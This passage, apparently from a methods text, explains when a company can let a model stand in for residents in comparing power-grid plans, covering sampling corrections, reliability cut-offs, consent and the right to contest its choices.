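The weights work only if the analyst knows each pair's chance of being asked about and none of those chances is zero. A program that always asks about the most informative pair gives most pairs no chance, and weighting cannot correct for that. The simplest solution is to base the correction on random pairs, such as the 18 test pairs that each stakeholder answers in the grid study. Alternatively, the program can choose pairs at random, with higher probabilities for more informative ones.

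In SEED-SET, the model's earlier answers influence which plans it compares next. A correction based on a random sample of these comparisons therefore applies only to the pairs the search visited. If the model's answers led the search away from plans the residents would have liked, correcting the final percentages will not recover those plans.

### When to use the model

The company can now decide how much to leave to the model. The cut-offs below are rules of thumb, and every group has to meet them separately:

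| Use of the model | When it is reasonable | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Mistakes are cheap and reversible, and the lower end of the interval for agreement is within 10 points of the ceiling | Approve the criterion and repeat the check after each update |
| For screening | The model is reliable on clear pairs but not on close ones | Check a random sample of rejected plans and compare the finalists |
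| Alongside people | The company wants an average or a trade-off, and the model makes the human sample noticeably more precise | Answer the reference sample that corrects the model |
| Not at all | The model does no better than a simple rule, misrepresents a group, or stands in for people who gave no answers or refused | Make the comparisons |

Suppose the ceiling is 92 per cent and the model agrees with a group on 88 per cent of 200 pairs. The interval runs from about 83.5 to 92.5 per cent, so the model meets the standard. It can choose alone which plans to simulate next, but it shouldn't decide which district gets a generator, whatever its score, because the people who lose out can't easily undo that decision.

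For screening, the check on rejected plans matters most. If no group would have kept any of 60 randomly chosen rejects, probably fewer than 5 per cent of the rejected plans were wrongly rejected. Using the model alongside people makes sense only if the extra precision could change a decision. Hullman and colleagues point out that a human sample large enough to measure the model's errors may already be large enough to answer the question.

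Stakeholders should know before they start whether a model will use their answers, and for what. Someone who agrees to answer 120 comparisons has not agreed to let a model answer thousands more in her name. The company should ask for that permission separately, let her withdraw it later, and make sure she still has a say if she refuses. If many members of a group refuse, those who accept may not represent it, so its members should make the comparisons themselves.

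Anyone whose electricity supply depends on the result should be able to contest it, even if they never answered a question. They may object to the criterion, the choice of measurements or particular answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends reporting how often the model chose each option, recording when it made no choice, and stating whose values it represents and how researchers obtained them. The company should publish these details for each group, along with the anonymised human answers. Someone outside the team that runs the model should hear objections and have the power to reopen a decision. When a group disputes a choice the model made on its behalf, its members should compare the two plans themselves, and their answers should replace the model's.
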